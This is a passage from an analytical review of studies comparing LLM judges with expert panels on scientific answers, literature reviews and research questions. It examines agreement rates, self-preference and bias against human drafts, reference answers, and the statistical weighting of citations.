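As calculated earlier, o3 could gain only about a quarter of a point by always choosing its own answers. It might also favour answers from other OpenAI models. *AlpacaEval* warns of a similar risk, that a judge may prefer models trained on its own outputs. OpenAI models wrote about a fifth of the answers on SciArena, so roughly a third of pairs compare an OpenAI answer with one from another company's model. The OpenAI models' average rating is about 70 points higher than the rest, so they should win about 60% of these pairs. A judge that always chose the OpenAI answer would do worse on them than o3 does overall. Such favouritism would therefore tend to lower o3's score, and it cannot explain why o3 came first.

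Lin and colleagues tried to limit the same bias in WildBench by having models from two companies write the checklists. SciArena's judges had no checklist, but the results suggest that self-preference could have had only a small effect.

### What pairwise votes can validate

Even if every vote were perfect, a judge's agreement with them on pairs of answers would not show what the judge gets wrong. To test ScholarQA-CS2, Hwang and colleagues hired five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. The experts ranked three reports per question as gold, silver or bronze, with ties allowed. Two experts ranked every set.

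The votes worked best for checking the ranking of systems. The benchmark's ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.40 with the experts' ranking. The correlation rose to 0.70 without Elicit, which the benchmark placed second and the experts fifth. The team had converted all the reports to a common format and suspects that this made Elicit's harder to read. SciArena also reformats its answers, so it could disadvantage some models in the same way.

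For single reports, the correlation was only 0.25. The benchmark matched the experts' preference on 51.6% of pairs, close to the 55.0% on which two experts agreed. Even on the pairs where both experts made the same choice, it matched them only 62.4% of the time, so it is not as close to a person as the first two percentages suggest. With other models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, overall agreement was between 51.5% and 57.1%.

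The votes were least useful for testing individual measures. The benchmark scores how many of the necessary points a report covers, how much of it is relevant, and how well its citations support its claims. In a smaller test on 60 pairs, its coverage scores matched the experts' overall preference only 25.0% of the time. When the same experts rated coverage itself, agreement rose to 58.3%. Many experts had evidently preferred a report for reasons other than coverage. One expert's rankings followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another's depended more on citations.

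The results for citations were similar. When experts chose which claims to check, they often picked claims the benchmark hadn't checked. Hwang and colleagues also asked 15 researchers to check 80 claims that the benchmark had checked. When deciding if a claim had full support, the researchers and the benchmark reached the same verdict in 69% of cases. For individual citations, they did so in 75%. In 85% of the disagreements, the researchers found the support incomplete and the benchmark's model accepted it.

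The choice of expert may also matter. The benchmark matched experts' overall preferences on 65.0% of 60 pairs when the experts picked questions near their field, and on 57.3% of 75 pairs when they wrote questions about their own research. Hwang and colleagues conclude that a model can stand in for a general researcher better than for a specialist. The samples are small enough that the difference could be due to chance, and the questions and one of the systems also changed between the two tests. But the researchers who voted in SciArena asked their own questions too, which may have made their votes harder for a judge to match.

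## Other expert panels: does the shortfall repeat?

On SciArena, the best judge matched researchers' votes 17 percentage points less often than a second researcher did. Several other teams have compared model judges with their own expert panels. The shortfalls they found range from none to 25 points or more.

Hwang and colleagues collected published figures for benchmarks that, like theirs, check an automatic score against experts' choices between pairs of answers. On OpenScholar's questions about scientific papers, experts agreed with each other on 68% of pairs, and the automatic score agreed with them on 50%. On DeepResearch Bench, a set of research tasks from many fields, the score agreed with experts on 71.3% of pairs, slightly more than the 68.4% on which experts agreed with each other. On DeepResearchGym, which uses questions from real users, Cohen's kappa was 0.87 between experts and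 0.72 between experts and the judge. These correspond to about 94% and 86% agreement if both outcomes are equally common. The benchmarks also test different systems, so the gaps are only roughly comparable.

### ResearchQA: two systems and 31 experts

For *ResearchQA*, Yifei, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write about 21,400 questions across 75 fields. The model worked from sections of survey articles, which summarise the research on a topic. One question is how the frequency of terms in a model's training data affects its numerical reasoning. Two AI systems, built on GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered some of the questions using passages from research papers. The team recruited 31 PhD-level annotators, nearly all doctoral students, to compare the two systems' answers, and used the most common verdict as the label for each pair.

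The experts agreed with each other 84% of the time. The team showed each model judge the question and both answers and asked which answer was better, then asked again with the answers in reverse order. The best judge, GPT-4.1-mini, agreed with the experts about 71% of the time, 12.7 points below the experts' own rate. Adding a rubric narrowed the gap to 9.6 points.

The simple model used earlier gives estimates close to those for SciArena, which were 90% for a researcher and 69% for o3. If two experts agree 84% of the time, each picks the better answer about 91% of the time. The judge picks it between 71% and 76% of the time, depending on how many votes each label is based on.

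The 84% may be higher than experts would reach on ordinary research questions. Yifei and colleagues wanted questions that different experts would grade alike, so they had a model rate how much valid answers to each question could vary and removed the questions with high ratings. The panel also covered a narrower range of fields than the benchmark. Fifteen of the experts worked on language processing and six on computer vision, and only a few came from any other field.

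The best judge, GPT-4.1-mini, also powered one of the systems, so it had written one of the two answers in every pair. Favouring its own answers could have raised or lowered its score, as with o3 on SciArena. Yifei and colleagues suggest that judges fall short because they lack expert knowledge, but we can't infer this from the 71% alone, since a judge biased towards its own style could get the same score.

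### LitReview Arena: five votes on each pair

*LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team from SciArena's, studied literature reviews, which are longer than SciArena's answers and have to organise a whole field. The researchers took topics from well-cited surveys of AI research and collected drafts from nine AI systems and from people. They recruited 105 annotators who had written AI papers and gave each one topics in their own area. Annotators saw two unlabelled drafts at a time and answered five questions: which had better coverage of the literature, support for its claims, structure and suggestions for research, and which was more useful overall as a starting point. They could also answer "tie" or "both bad" to each question. The team collected about 3,000 of these five-part judgments.

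In one pair of drafts, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 reviewed the brain's dopamine reward system. The expert preferred Claude's structure but chose Grok's draft on the other four questions. On coverage, the expert objected that Claude's draft did not explain that researchers still have no unified account of how the dopamine circuit works.

To test a model judge, the team gave 500 pairs to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, with the same five questions.

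| Question | Experts agree with each other | Judge agrees with experts | Two judges agree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall utility | 86.1% | 60.6% | 74.7% |
| Literature coverage | 83.3% | 58.6% | 78.3% |
| Structure | 63.9% | 59.8% | 74.7% |
| Claim support | 55.6% | 55.4% | 74.7% |
| Research suggestions | 55.6% | 62.0% | 73.9% |

The judge's score hardly changes from one question to the next, while the experts' agreement with each other varies by 30 points. On overall utility, the judge scores about 25 points below the experts. On claim support, it matches them only because their own agreement is low. Their rate of 55.6% is close to the 50% expected from guessing, so matching it is weak evidence that the judge is reliable.

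The expert figures probably come from only about 36 comparisons, since all five equal a whole number out of 36 (31 out of 36, for example, is 86.1%). The margin of error would then be about 11 points for overall utility and 16 for claim support and research suggestions. Chance could easily explain the judge's six-point lead over the experts on research suggestions, but not its shortfall on overall utility.

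This table doesn't fully support some of the paper's conclusions. The two judges agreed with each other more often than the experts did on structure and research suggestions, although *LitReview Arena* states that experts agree more consistently than judges on both. On individual pairs, the judge matched experts slightly less often on coverage than on structure or suggestions, and its shortfall on coverage was almost as large as on overall utility. These results don't support the paper's description of the judge as adequate on coverage and unreliable on structure and suggestions, which require more synthesis. The leaderboards support that description better, since the judge's Spearman correlation with the experts is 0.55 for coverage and between 0.43 and 0.47 for the other questions.

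The scoring rule also lowers the judge's numbers. When an expert votes for a tie or "both bad", the judge gets half a point whatever it answers. If a share t of the votes are neutral in this way and the judge matches a share a of the rest, then

score = a(1 − t) + t/2.

With one neutral vote in five, a perfect judge would score only 90%, and a judge that scored 60.6% would have matched 63% of the votes with a winner. This correction is too small to explain the shortfall on overall utility. About 70% of all votes would have to be neutral for the judge's agreement on votes with a winner to reach 86%.

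### Why human drafts fell to eighth place

The experts preferred the drafts written by people. Of the 904 comparisons between a human and an AI draft that had a winner, the AI draft won 208, or 23%. But the judge ranked the human drafts eighth out of ten.

| Writer of the draft | Experts' rating for overall utility | Judge's rating for overall utility |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,669 (1st) | 310 (8th) |
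| GPT-5.2 | 1,449 (2nd) | 2,490 (1st) |
| Sonar Deep Research | 1,286 (3rd) | 2,096 (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,136 (4th) | 1,068 (4th) |
| Qwen Deep Research | 1,117 (5th) | 1,370 (3rd) |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 874 (6th) | 761 (6th) |
| Qwen3 235B | 836 (7th) | 923 (5th) |
| Grok 4 | 799 (8th) | 521 (7th) |
| GLM 4.6 | 434 (9th) | 251 (9th) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 400 (10th) | 165 (10th) |

Almost all of the disagreement between the two rankings comes from the human drafts. The paper reports a Spearman correlation of 0.467 on overall utility, although the ratings above give 0.64. Without the human drafts, the correlation is 0.97, which means the judge ranked the nine AI systems in nearly the same order as the experts.

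The human drafts probably also explain much of the judge's low agreement with experts on single pairs. The judge's ratings imply that it would prefer a human draft to an average AI draft only about 18% of the time, while experts did so 77% of the time. The two could then agree on at most about 41% of these pairs, which make up roughly three in ten of all comparisons. To reach the overall figure of 60.6%, the judge would have to match experts on about 70% of the pairs in which both drafts came from AI. This is an estimate from published totals. The human ceiling would probably also fall without the human drafts, because experts are likely to agree with each other more often when comparing a human draft with an AI draft, where their preference is lopsided.

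*LitReview Arena* attributes the reversal to a bias towards AI writing, in which the judge mistakes a model's fluent style for quality. This is plausible, but the study did not vary style while keeping content fixed. The human drafts may also differ from the AI drafts in length, layout or choice of papers.

Other judges did better. With the same plain instructions, the correlation with the experts' ranking on overall utility was 0.64 for Llama 4 Maverick, 0.77 for GPT-5.4 and 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Showing the judges past expert votes raised all three correlations. But a judge can make a serious mistake and still reach a correlation of 0.8. For example, a judge that put the nine AI systems in exactly the experts' order but placed the human drafts sixth would score 0.82.

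### Two judges can agree and both be wrong

On the overall-utility verdicts, Qwen3-235B agreed with DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from a different company, about 75% of the time, but with the experts only 60.6% of the time. A developer with no expert votes might mistake the agreement between the two judges for a sign that both are reliable.

Suppose both judges match the experts on 61% of pairs. If they made their mistakes independently, they would agree with each other on only about 52% of pairs (0.61² + 0.39²). They would agree somewhat more often if some pairs were easy and others hard. At the extreme, both would always be right on 22% of pairs and guess at random on the rest, giving 61% accuracy and 61% agreement. The judges could agree on 75% of pairs only if they made many of the same mistakes.

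Adding a second judge and keeping only the verdicts on which both agree would therefore remove the mistakes that only one judge makes, but not these shared errors, such as a bias against human drafts.

### Judging whether a research question is new

Judges and experts disagreed even more about novelty. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared research questions written by AI with those addressed in 746 recently published computer-science papers. For each paper, a language model worked out the research question from the paper's contributions and the gaps it addressed in earlier work. Other models then read that earlier work and wrote five questions of their own.

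For 50 of these cases, two experts judged whether the paper's question or GPT-5.5's best one was less obvious, without knowing which was which. Two model judges used the same scoring guide.

| | Paper's question less obvious | GPT-5.5's question less obvious | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 39 | 7 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 28 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 41 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 26 | 15 |

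The experts agreed with each other on 60% of the cases and the judges agreed with each other on 52%, but a judge and an expert agreed on only 22% to 40%. These rates partly reflect the two sides' opposite preferences, which Cohen's kappa corrects for. Kappa, calculated from the table, is between 0.03 and 0.06 for every pair of judge and expert, so after this correction the judges' verdicts were almost no help in predicting the experts' verdicts on particular cases. But the experts' kappa with each other is only 0.21, so they shared a general preference for the papers' questions more than they agreed on particular cases.

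Some features of the design favoured the AI questions in the judges' scores. A model wins a comparison if any one of its five questions scores above the paper's, so chance alone gives it an advantage. On the full data set, GPT-5.5 also beat the paper's question on non-obviousness more often when both judges saw the questions together (49% of cases) than when they scored each question separately (27%). The papers' questions weren't purely human, because a model had reconstructed them using information about what the paper went on to do.

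Experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow, amounting to small changes to a background paper. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked the judges directly which question was less tied to its sources, Gemini chose the paper's question over GPT-5.5's in 41 of the 50 cases, and DeepSeek did so in 45. The judges could apparently detect the narrowness but did not treat it as making a question less novel.

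The team also reports that these verdicts on narrowness matched one expert's verdicts on novelty in 72% to 76% of cases. Always choosing the paper's question, without reading either one, would have matched that expert in 78% of cases. The team treats the match as strong evidence that narrowness shapes experts' views, but it shows only that the judges and the expert both favoured the papers' questions, not that narrowness was the expert's reason.

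In a second test, a new prompt led Gemini 3.1 Pro to write broader questions. On 50 new cases, the experts still preferred the papers' questions, in 62% and 56% of cases. As a judge, Gemini picked the AI questions over the papers' by 25 to 11, while DeepSeek was almost evenly split. Agreement between judges and experts was still only 30% to 40%.

### Panels that found little or no shortfall

AI judges can match experts on technical scientific material. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, tested whether AI systems can find formulas that describe scientific data. They used AI judges to decide whether a formula that a model wrote from memory has the same form as a published one, to check a formula against a list of scientific requirements, and to grade on a five-level scale how much of a hidden formula a system had recovered.

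Five researchers with scientific training labelled 135 items for each task, without seeing the judges' answers. The judges' kappas with the experts' majority label were 0.77 for comparing forms, 0.82 for checking requirements and 0.84 for grading recovery. The average kappas between pairs of experts were 0.76, 0.87 and 0.84. For comparison, o3's score on SciArena-Eval corresponds to a kappa of 0.30.

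Comparing the judges with a majority label slightly favours the judges, but their kappas against individual experts were still between 0.66 and 0.88. On the five-level scale, the judge agreed exactly with the experts on only 67% of items, but was within one level of them on 98.5%.

Each of these tasks gives the judge the standard to apply. To compare two formulas, the judge receives the published one and rules about what counts as the same form. Rearranging terms is allowed, but a straight-line relationship does not match a power law. To check scientific requirements, the judge receives a list of them and can run code to test, for example, whether a formula ever predicts a negative value for a quantity that can't be negative. It never has to decide what makes a formula valuable, or which of two good formulas a scientist would prefer.

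*InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found no shortfall for GPT-6 Astra on a more open task, in which AI judges scored AI-generated research ideas for contribution, importance, soundness and novelty. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with experts' scores at 0.59, compared with 0.57 between experts. A weaker judge, Qwen3.8-27B, reached only 0.43. The judges received related papers with each idea when scoring every quality except novelty. None of the ideas came from people, so the test could not reveal the bias against human work that appeared in the literature reviews.

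A smaller study, *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), compared reports from AI systems that carry out research projects on their own. GPT-5.5 and five experts judged each of ten pairs of reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. With only ten pairs, GPT-5.5's true rate could be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

### What separates large shortfalls from small ones

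The table shows the studies that report agreement on pairs. They count ties differently, so only large differences in the last column mean much.

| Study | Texts compared | Experts agree with each other | Judge agrees with experts | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciArena | AI answers | 82% | 65% | −17 |
| Yifei and colleagues | AI answers | 84% | 71% | −13 |
| *LitReview Arena*, overall utility | human and AI reviews | 86% | 61% | −25 |
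| Sinhahajari and colleagues, first test | questions from papers and from AI | 60% | 22–40% | −20 to −38 |
| Hwang and colleagues | AI reports | 55% | 52% | −3 |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | AI reports | 58% | 68% | +10 |

Much of the variation in the shortfall comes from the experts. GPT-5.5 matched experts on research reports about as often as o3 did on SciArena, but its shortfall was smaller because the experts on those reports agreed with each other far less often than SciArena's did. A small shortfall can therefore mean either that the judge is good or that the experts share no standard for it to match. The second explanation seems to fit the claim-support votes on literature reviews.

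Judges don't always fall short when experts agree with each other, though. Huang and colleagues' experts agreed closely, and the judges agreed with them about as closely. In SciArena, ResearchQA and LitReview Arena, experts also agreed on which text was better overall, but the judge had to infer what they valued.

Including human work also seems to matter. In both studies that included it, the judges' general preference was the opposite of the experts'. By contrast, judges and experts ranked the AI-written literature reviews in nearly the same order. SciArena and ResearchQA compared only AI answers and still found shortfalls of 17 and 13 points, so a bias against human writing cannot be the whole explanation.

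The results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that the strength of the judge also matters. The three judges with the largest shortfalls on long answers (o3, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-235B) all date from 2025. No one has published results for a late-2026 model on the same votes.

These comparisons do not show the cause, because the studies differ in several ways at once. For example, Huang and colleagues gave their judges the relevant scientific knowledge, a narrower question and, for two of the three tasks, the ability to run code. Any of these could explain why the judges did so well.

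## Controlled comparisons: is domain knowledge what judges lack?

Controlled experiments change one thing at a time, unlike the comparisons between expert panels. Some change the people and keep the answers and the judge the same, while others change what the judge knows.

### The same answers, shown to experts and lay people

For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 prompts about diet and 25 about mental health. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo each answered all of them. Ten registered dietitians, averaging 9.6 years in the field, compared the two answers to each diet prompt. Ten clinical psychologists, averaging 15.2 years, did the same for mental health. Ten lay people per field, recruited through the crowdsourcing site Prolific, and a GPT-4 judge then compared the same pairs.

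The judge used two prompts, the ordinary *AlpacaEval* prompt and one that told it to act as an expert dietitian or clinical psychologist.

| | Diet | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Judge agrees with experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge agrees with lay people | 80% | 80% |
| Judge acting as an expert agrees with experts | 68% | 64% |
| Judge acting as an expert agrees with lay people | 76% | 76% |

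The judge's verdicts are the same in the second and third rows, so the difference in agreement must come from the people. The subject's difficulty alone cannot explain why the judge matched lay people more often than experts. Lay people may have been easier to match because they agreed with each other more, but the published comparison doesn't report how often they agreed.

Judges fall short of experts here much as they do on SciArena. In the simple model used earlier, a dietitian picks the better answer about 85% of the time and the judge about 70%. For mental health, the figures are 83% for the expert and 65% for the judge. The estimate for o3 on SciArena was 69%.

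But the study is small. The judge's scores are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that each of the 25 prompts counted once. If so, the difference between experts and lay people is four prompts in diet and five in mental health. Szymanski and colleagues report that the difference is highly significant (p < 0.0001), but a value that small is plausible only if they treated all 250 votes in each group as independent, which they weren't, because ten people voted on the same 25 prompts. Counting prompts instead, and combining the two fields, gives a p-value of about 0.05.

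The expert prompt has an even smaller effect, equivalent to one prompt per field. If it changed a single verdict in each field, on a pair where experts and lay people disagreed, agreement with experts would rise by 4 points and agreement with lay people would fall by 4, as in the table. The paper's abstract gives only the higher figures for agreement with experts, 68% and 64%.

### What the experts objected to

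The experts and the judge also explained their choices, and some of the experts' objections depended on knowledge of the field. One dietitian rejected a claim about carbohydrates as misleading, and another complained that an answer failed to warn a person with diabetes about the dangers of a ketogenic diet. A psychologist called one answer "harmful, bad" because it told readers what condition they probably had from a few vague symptoms. The judge often overlooked such problems, and its explanations mostly repeated details from the prompt and the answers.

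Other objections were about what suits a client. Experts wanted short, plain answers, while the judge tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer. One psychologist praised a brief list of symptoms because a longer one might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The judge might have chosen the longer answer even if it had all the domain knowledge in both. It agreed with the experts more often when an answer advised seeing a professional.

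The judge's explanations are weak evidence of why it chose an answer. The software recorded which answer GPT-4 rated as more likely to be better, then asked it to explain the choice. The explanation could not have influenced the verdict, and GPT-4 had no chance to check the facts before choosing.

For each pair, the experts and the judge also answered two narrower questions, on matters such as accuracy or clarity. If missing knowledge were the main problem, the judge should do worst on accuracy. In mental health, it did best on accuracy, scoring 80%, compared with 60% to 70% in the other categories. In diet, it scored 56% on accuracy, about the same as on clarity, educational value and fit to the individual. With only about ten questions per category, these scores are inconclusive, but they don't suggest that the judge was especially weak on accuracy.

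None of the answers cited papers, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier. The study shows that an older judge could resemble lay people more than experts on health advice. Its explanations suggest that both knowledge and taste contributed.

### Are judges generally closer to lay people?

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern across many tasks. They assembled JUDGE-BENCH, 20 data sets with more than 70,000 human-rated items, and had 11 models rate the same items. On numerical scales, every model's ratings correlated better with lay people's than with experts'. The team suggests that lay people may rely on surface features while experts apply stricter standards, but calls this explanation speculative.

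The two groups mostly rated different things, which could explain the result just as well. For example, lay people rated whether a reply sounded natural in a conversation, while experts rated translations. GPT-4o's correlations with lay people on conversations were 0.66 and 0.69, and its correlations with experts on translations from 2023 were 0.17 and 0.22. But its highest correlation on any of these scales was 0.82, with experts rating solutions to school maths problems.

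In one data set, experts and crowdworkers rated the safety of the same chatbot replies. Cohen's kappa was −0.20 between GPT-4o and the experts, and −0.22 between GPT-4o and the crowdworkers. We can learn little about expertise from this comparison, because the AI judges hardly ever called a reply safe and so disagreed with both groups.

Narayanan's comparison of news summaries, described earlier, also kept the texts the same, but the judge agreed much more with experts than with crowdworkers. Judges therefore do not always agree more with lay people than with experts, and the health study's result may not apply to scientific answers.

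### Giving the judge the right answer

A more direct test of missing knowledge is to supply it and see whether the judge improves. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) did this, mainly with finance questions. Professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, spending about an hour on each. One is about how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts. The team added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and corrected their reference answers, which GPT-4 had written. Of those 40 answers, 15 were wrong or badly reasoned.

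Six models answered all 200 questions, and people marked each answer right or wrong. The researchers then made 604 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. Five of the models judged which answer in each pair was right. Each judge saw the pairs with no reference answer, with its own answer to the question, or with a correct answer written by a person.

The judges had also answered the questions themselves, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge got right from those it got wrong. The table shows Cohen's kappa between each of three judges and the human markers.

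| Judge | Its own answer to the question was | No reference | Its own answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o judged well on questions it could answer and poorly on the rest. Its kappa on the questions it got wrong was 0.30, which happens to equal o3's on SciArena-Eval. Those questions might be harder to judge for other reasons, but giving GPT-4o a correct answer raised its kappa to 0.83 on the same pairs, so most of the shortfall came from not having the right answer. With a correct answer, the small Qwen model judged these questions much better than GPT-4o did without one.

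The improvement depended on having a correct answer to the question, not just more text to read. The researchers tested several kinds of reference with all five judges, using questions GPT-4o could answer. The average kappa was 0.69 with a correct answer from a person and 0.61 with a checked answer from GPT-4o, a difference within the margin of error. It was 0.50 with an answer to a different question, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with an answer that someone had edited to make it wrong. Judges given a wrong reference often rejected correct answers.

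*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports a similar pattern on tasks that often have no single right answer. A strong reference answer raised the average accuracy of 11 open-weight judges, and weaker judges gained the most. Agreement between the judges also rose from 76.6% to 81.4% of pairs, though judges can agree because they share a mistake.

The results of Krumdick and colleagues don't transfer directly to SciArena. Their questions have definite answers, and they left out the 14% of answers on which the markers reached no clear verdict. The markers could also see the correct answer, so giving it to the judge supplied both the missing facts and the standard that the markers used. In finance, the facts and the standard are nearly the same. On a question about the state of a research field, a judge could have all the facts and still fail to pick the answer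 a specialist would prefer.

### When the reference contradicts what the judge knows

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges follow a reference that conflicts with their own knowledge. They gave 13 judges short factual questions and told them to mark an answer correct if it matched the reference. They then replaced the true references with false ones. One question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The reference and the answer both named Bing Russell instead of Shere Khan, so the judge should have marked the answer correct. GPT-4o rejected it on the grounds that the reference was wrong.

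The drop was largest on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the researchers took the false reference at random from another question. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Accuracy with true references | Accuracy with false references |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

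GPT-4o had the relevant facts and used them despite instructions not to. A judge's accuracy hardly changed when the false reference matched the answer the judge itself would have given. Accuracy fell more when the reference named someone famous, and less for facts that change quickly, about which a model is likely to be less certain.

Judges may therefore overrule a reference when they are confident and follow it otherwise. That would explain why wrong references did mislead the judges in the finance study, where the errors were subtle and the questions difficult. Similarly, in the test by Lee and colleagues, GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell by only 22 points when the false references were plausible.

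The team concludes that the problem persists as models become more capable. Its results support this for larger models, which were not consistently better than smaller ones in the same family, but not for newer models. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets, while GPT-4o lost up to 48.7. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B also did far better than the ordinary one. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step did not have the same effect and increased its loss on SciQ to 66.2 points.

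### Solving a problem and misjudging the answers

Judges can also fail to use what they know. For *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), a separate team from DSArena's, had 12 open-weight models try to solve problems in maths, science and other subjects. Each model then had to pick the correct one of two answers to the same problem. On average, the models picked the wrong answer for between 14% and 37% of the problems they had solved.

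In one example, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on the graph of y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2, the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B solved this correctly on its own. As a judge, it approved an answer that gave (2, 2) and the sum 4, and criticised the answer that matched its own solution.

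The table shows four of the models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Solves the question | Picks the correct answer | Picks it when given the solution | Misjudges questions it solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.0% | 51.0% | 75.2% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 46.1% | 56.3% | 92.8% | 37.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 59.6% | 46.1% | 73.4% | 47.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.7% | 66.0% | 92.6% | 24.5% |

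Lucky guesses explain some of this apparent gap between solving and judging. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing gets 25% of them right. Qwen2.5-7B solved only 32%, so about seven in ten of its correct answers could have been guesses, which would not help it judge. For the strongest model in the table, only about one correct answer in eight would be a guess, which is too few to explain why it misjudged a quarter of the questions it had solved.

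Lucky guesses matter less in maths, where the model has to produce the answer itself. Qwen2.5-7B misjudged 33.7% of the maths problems it had solved, and the largest DeepSeek model misjudged 6.9%. Models do sometimes fail to use what they know when judging, but the stronger reasoning model did so much less often.

Sun, Yu and colleagues reduced the gap by training Qwen2.5-7B to solve each problem before judging answers to it, with rewards for both steps. The share of solved problems that it misjudged fell from 37.3% to 21.1%, compared with 30.4% when they rewarded only the verdict. Using its knowledge better raised the model's accuracy at finding correct answers by 8.8 points, but raised its agreement with people's votes on general chat by only 3.9.

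### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge?

A judge may lack the relevant facts, or it may have them and fail to apply them. In the first case, a correct reference should help mainly on questions the judge cannot answer, and judges should improve as models gain knowledge. In the second, a reference should also help on questions the judge can answer. More knowledge alone would do little, but having the judge solve the problem before judging should help.

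The finance study shows signs of both. Giving GPT-4o a correct answer raised its kappa by 0.53 on questions it had got wrong and by 0.14 on the roughly 70% it had got right. If the pairs were spread evenly across the questions, about three-fifths of the improvement came from supplying missing knowledge and two-fifths from helping the judge use what it already knew. These shares are approximate because kappas do not average exactly.

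Stronger models know more, and in the maths tests the strongest reasoning models also misjudged fewer of the problems they could solve. If the shortfall on SciArena came mainly from judges lacking knowledge or failing to apply it, GPT-5 should agree with researchers more often than the older o3. But even at high reasoning effort, GPT-5 agreed with them 63.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for o3. The margin of error on that difference is about three points, so GPT-5 could be slightly better, but a large improvement is unlikely.

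This is only one pair of models, released a few months apart. Researchers also preferred o3's scientific answers to GPT-5's, so GPT-5 may not have known more of the science that mattered. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 offer a wider contrast. False references lowered GPT-4.1's SciQ score by 41 points and GPT-5's by only about two, yet on SciArena-Eval GPT-4.1 scored 61.9%, between GPT-5's scores at medium and high effort. The false-reference test measures instruction-following more than knowledge, but the comparison shows that a judge can improve greatly at one part of the job without agreeing more with researchers.

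Domain knowledge could still matter in a form that these tests do not measure. Recognizing that an eight-week pot experiment is weak evidence about field conditions is a different skill from answering an exam question, and models may be slower to learn it. Neither GPT-5 nor o3 had the text of the cited papers, and researchers may also have voted for qualities other than correctness, as the psychologists did when they preferred shorter answers.

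A version of the finance experiment could help separate these explanations. A specialist who had not seen the two answers would write a short, correct answer to each SciArena question, and the judge would vote with and without that answer. If agreement rose mainly on questions the judge had answered badly, missing knowledge would be the likely cause. If agreement stayed near 65%, something else would have to be the cause.

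## Statistical studies of votes: do judges need to read the cited papers?

AI judges may also agree less with experts because they cannot see the cited papers. If researchers often reject answers whose citations don't support their claims, a judge without the papers cannot check for this problem.

Unsupported citations are common. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues found 50% to 90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. It also reports van Dort and Heuss's finding that a model can attach a citation to a statement that did not come from the cited passage. A citation is therefore weak evidence that a claim is sound. To find out how much this matters to researchers, two teams have analysed votes the researchers had already cast.

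### Estimating what a citation is worth

Both teams use regression, a method for estimating how several factors together relate to an outcome. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the version that SciArena uses. LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, wanted to know how much of a chatbot's rating came from long or heavily formatted answers. It added a term for each such feature to the Bradley–Terry model:

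log-odds that A wins = strength of A's model − strength of B's model + γ × difference in the feature.

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, and γ (gamma) is the feature's coefficient.

The meaning of a coefficient depends on how researchers measure the difference between two answers. LMSYS divides the difference by the two answers' total, so 20 extra tokens (words or parts of words) count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. It then rescales the results so that different features can be compared. The usual way to do this is to make one unit equal to one standard deviation, a measure of how much pairs typically differ.

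Zhao and colleagues follow the same approach and report a coefficient of 0.155 for supporting citations, but they do not say how they scaled citations. With the usual scaling, if the two models are equally strong, an answer that is one standard deviation ahead on supporting citations wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.155), or about 54% instead of 50%. If they used raw counts, five extra supporting citations would raise the chance to 68%.

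The usual scaling is much more likely. If the length coefficient of 0.141 applied to each token, an answer only 20 tokens longer would win 94% of the time. Zhao and colleagues also compare their coefficients directly with those from *Search Arena*, which used normalised differences.

### Researchers and web users treat weak citations differently

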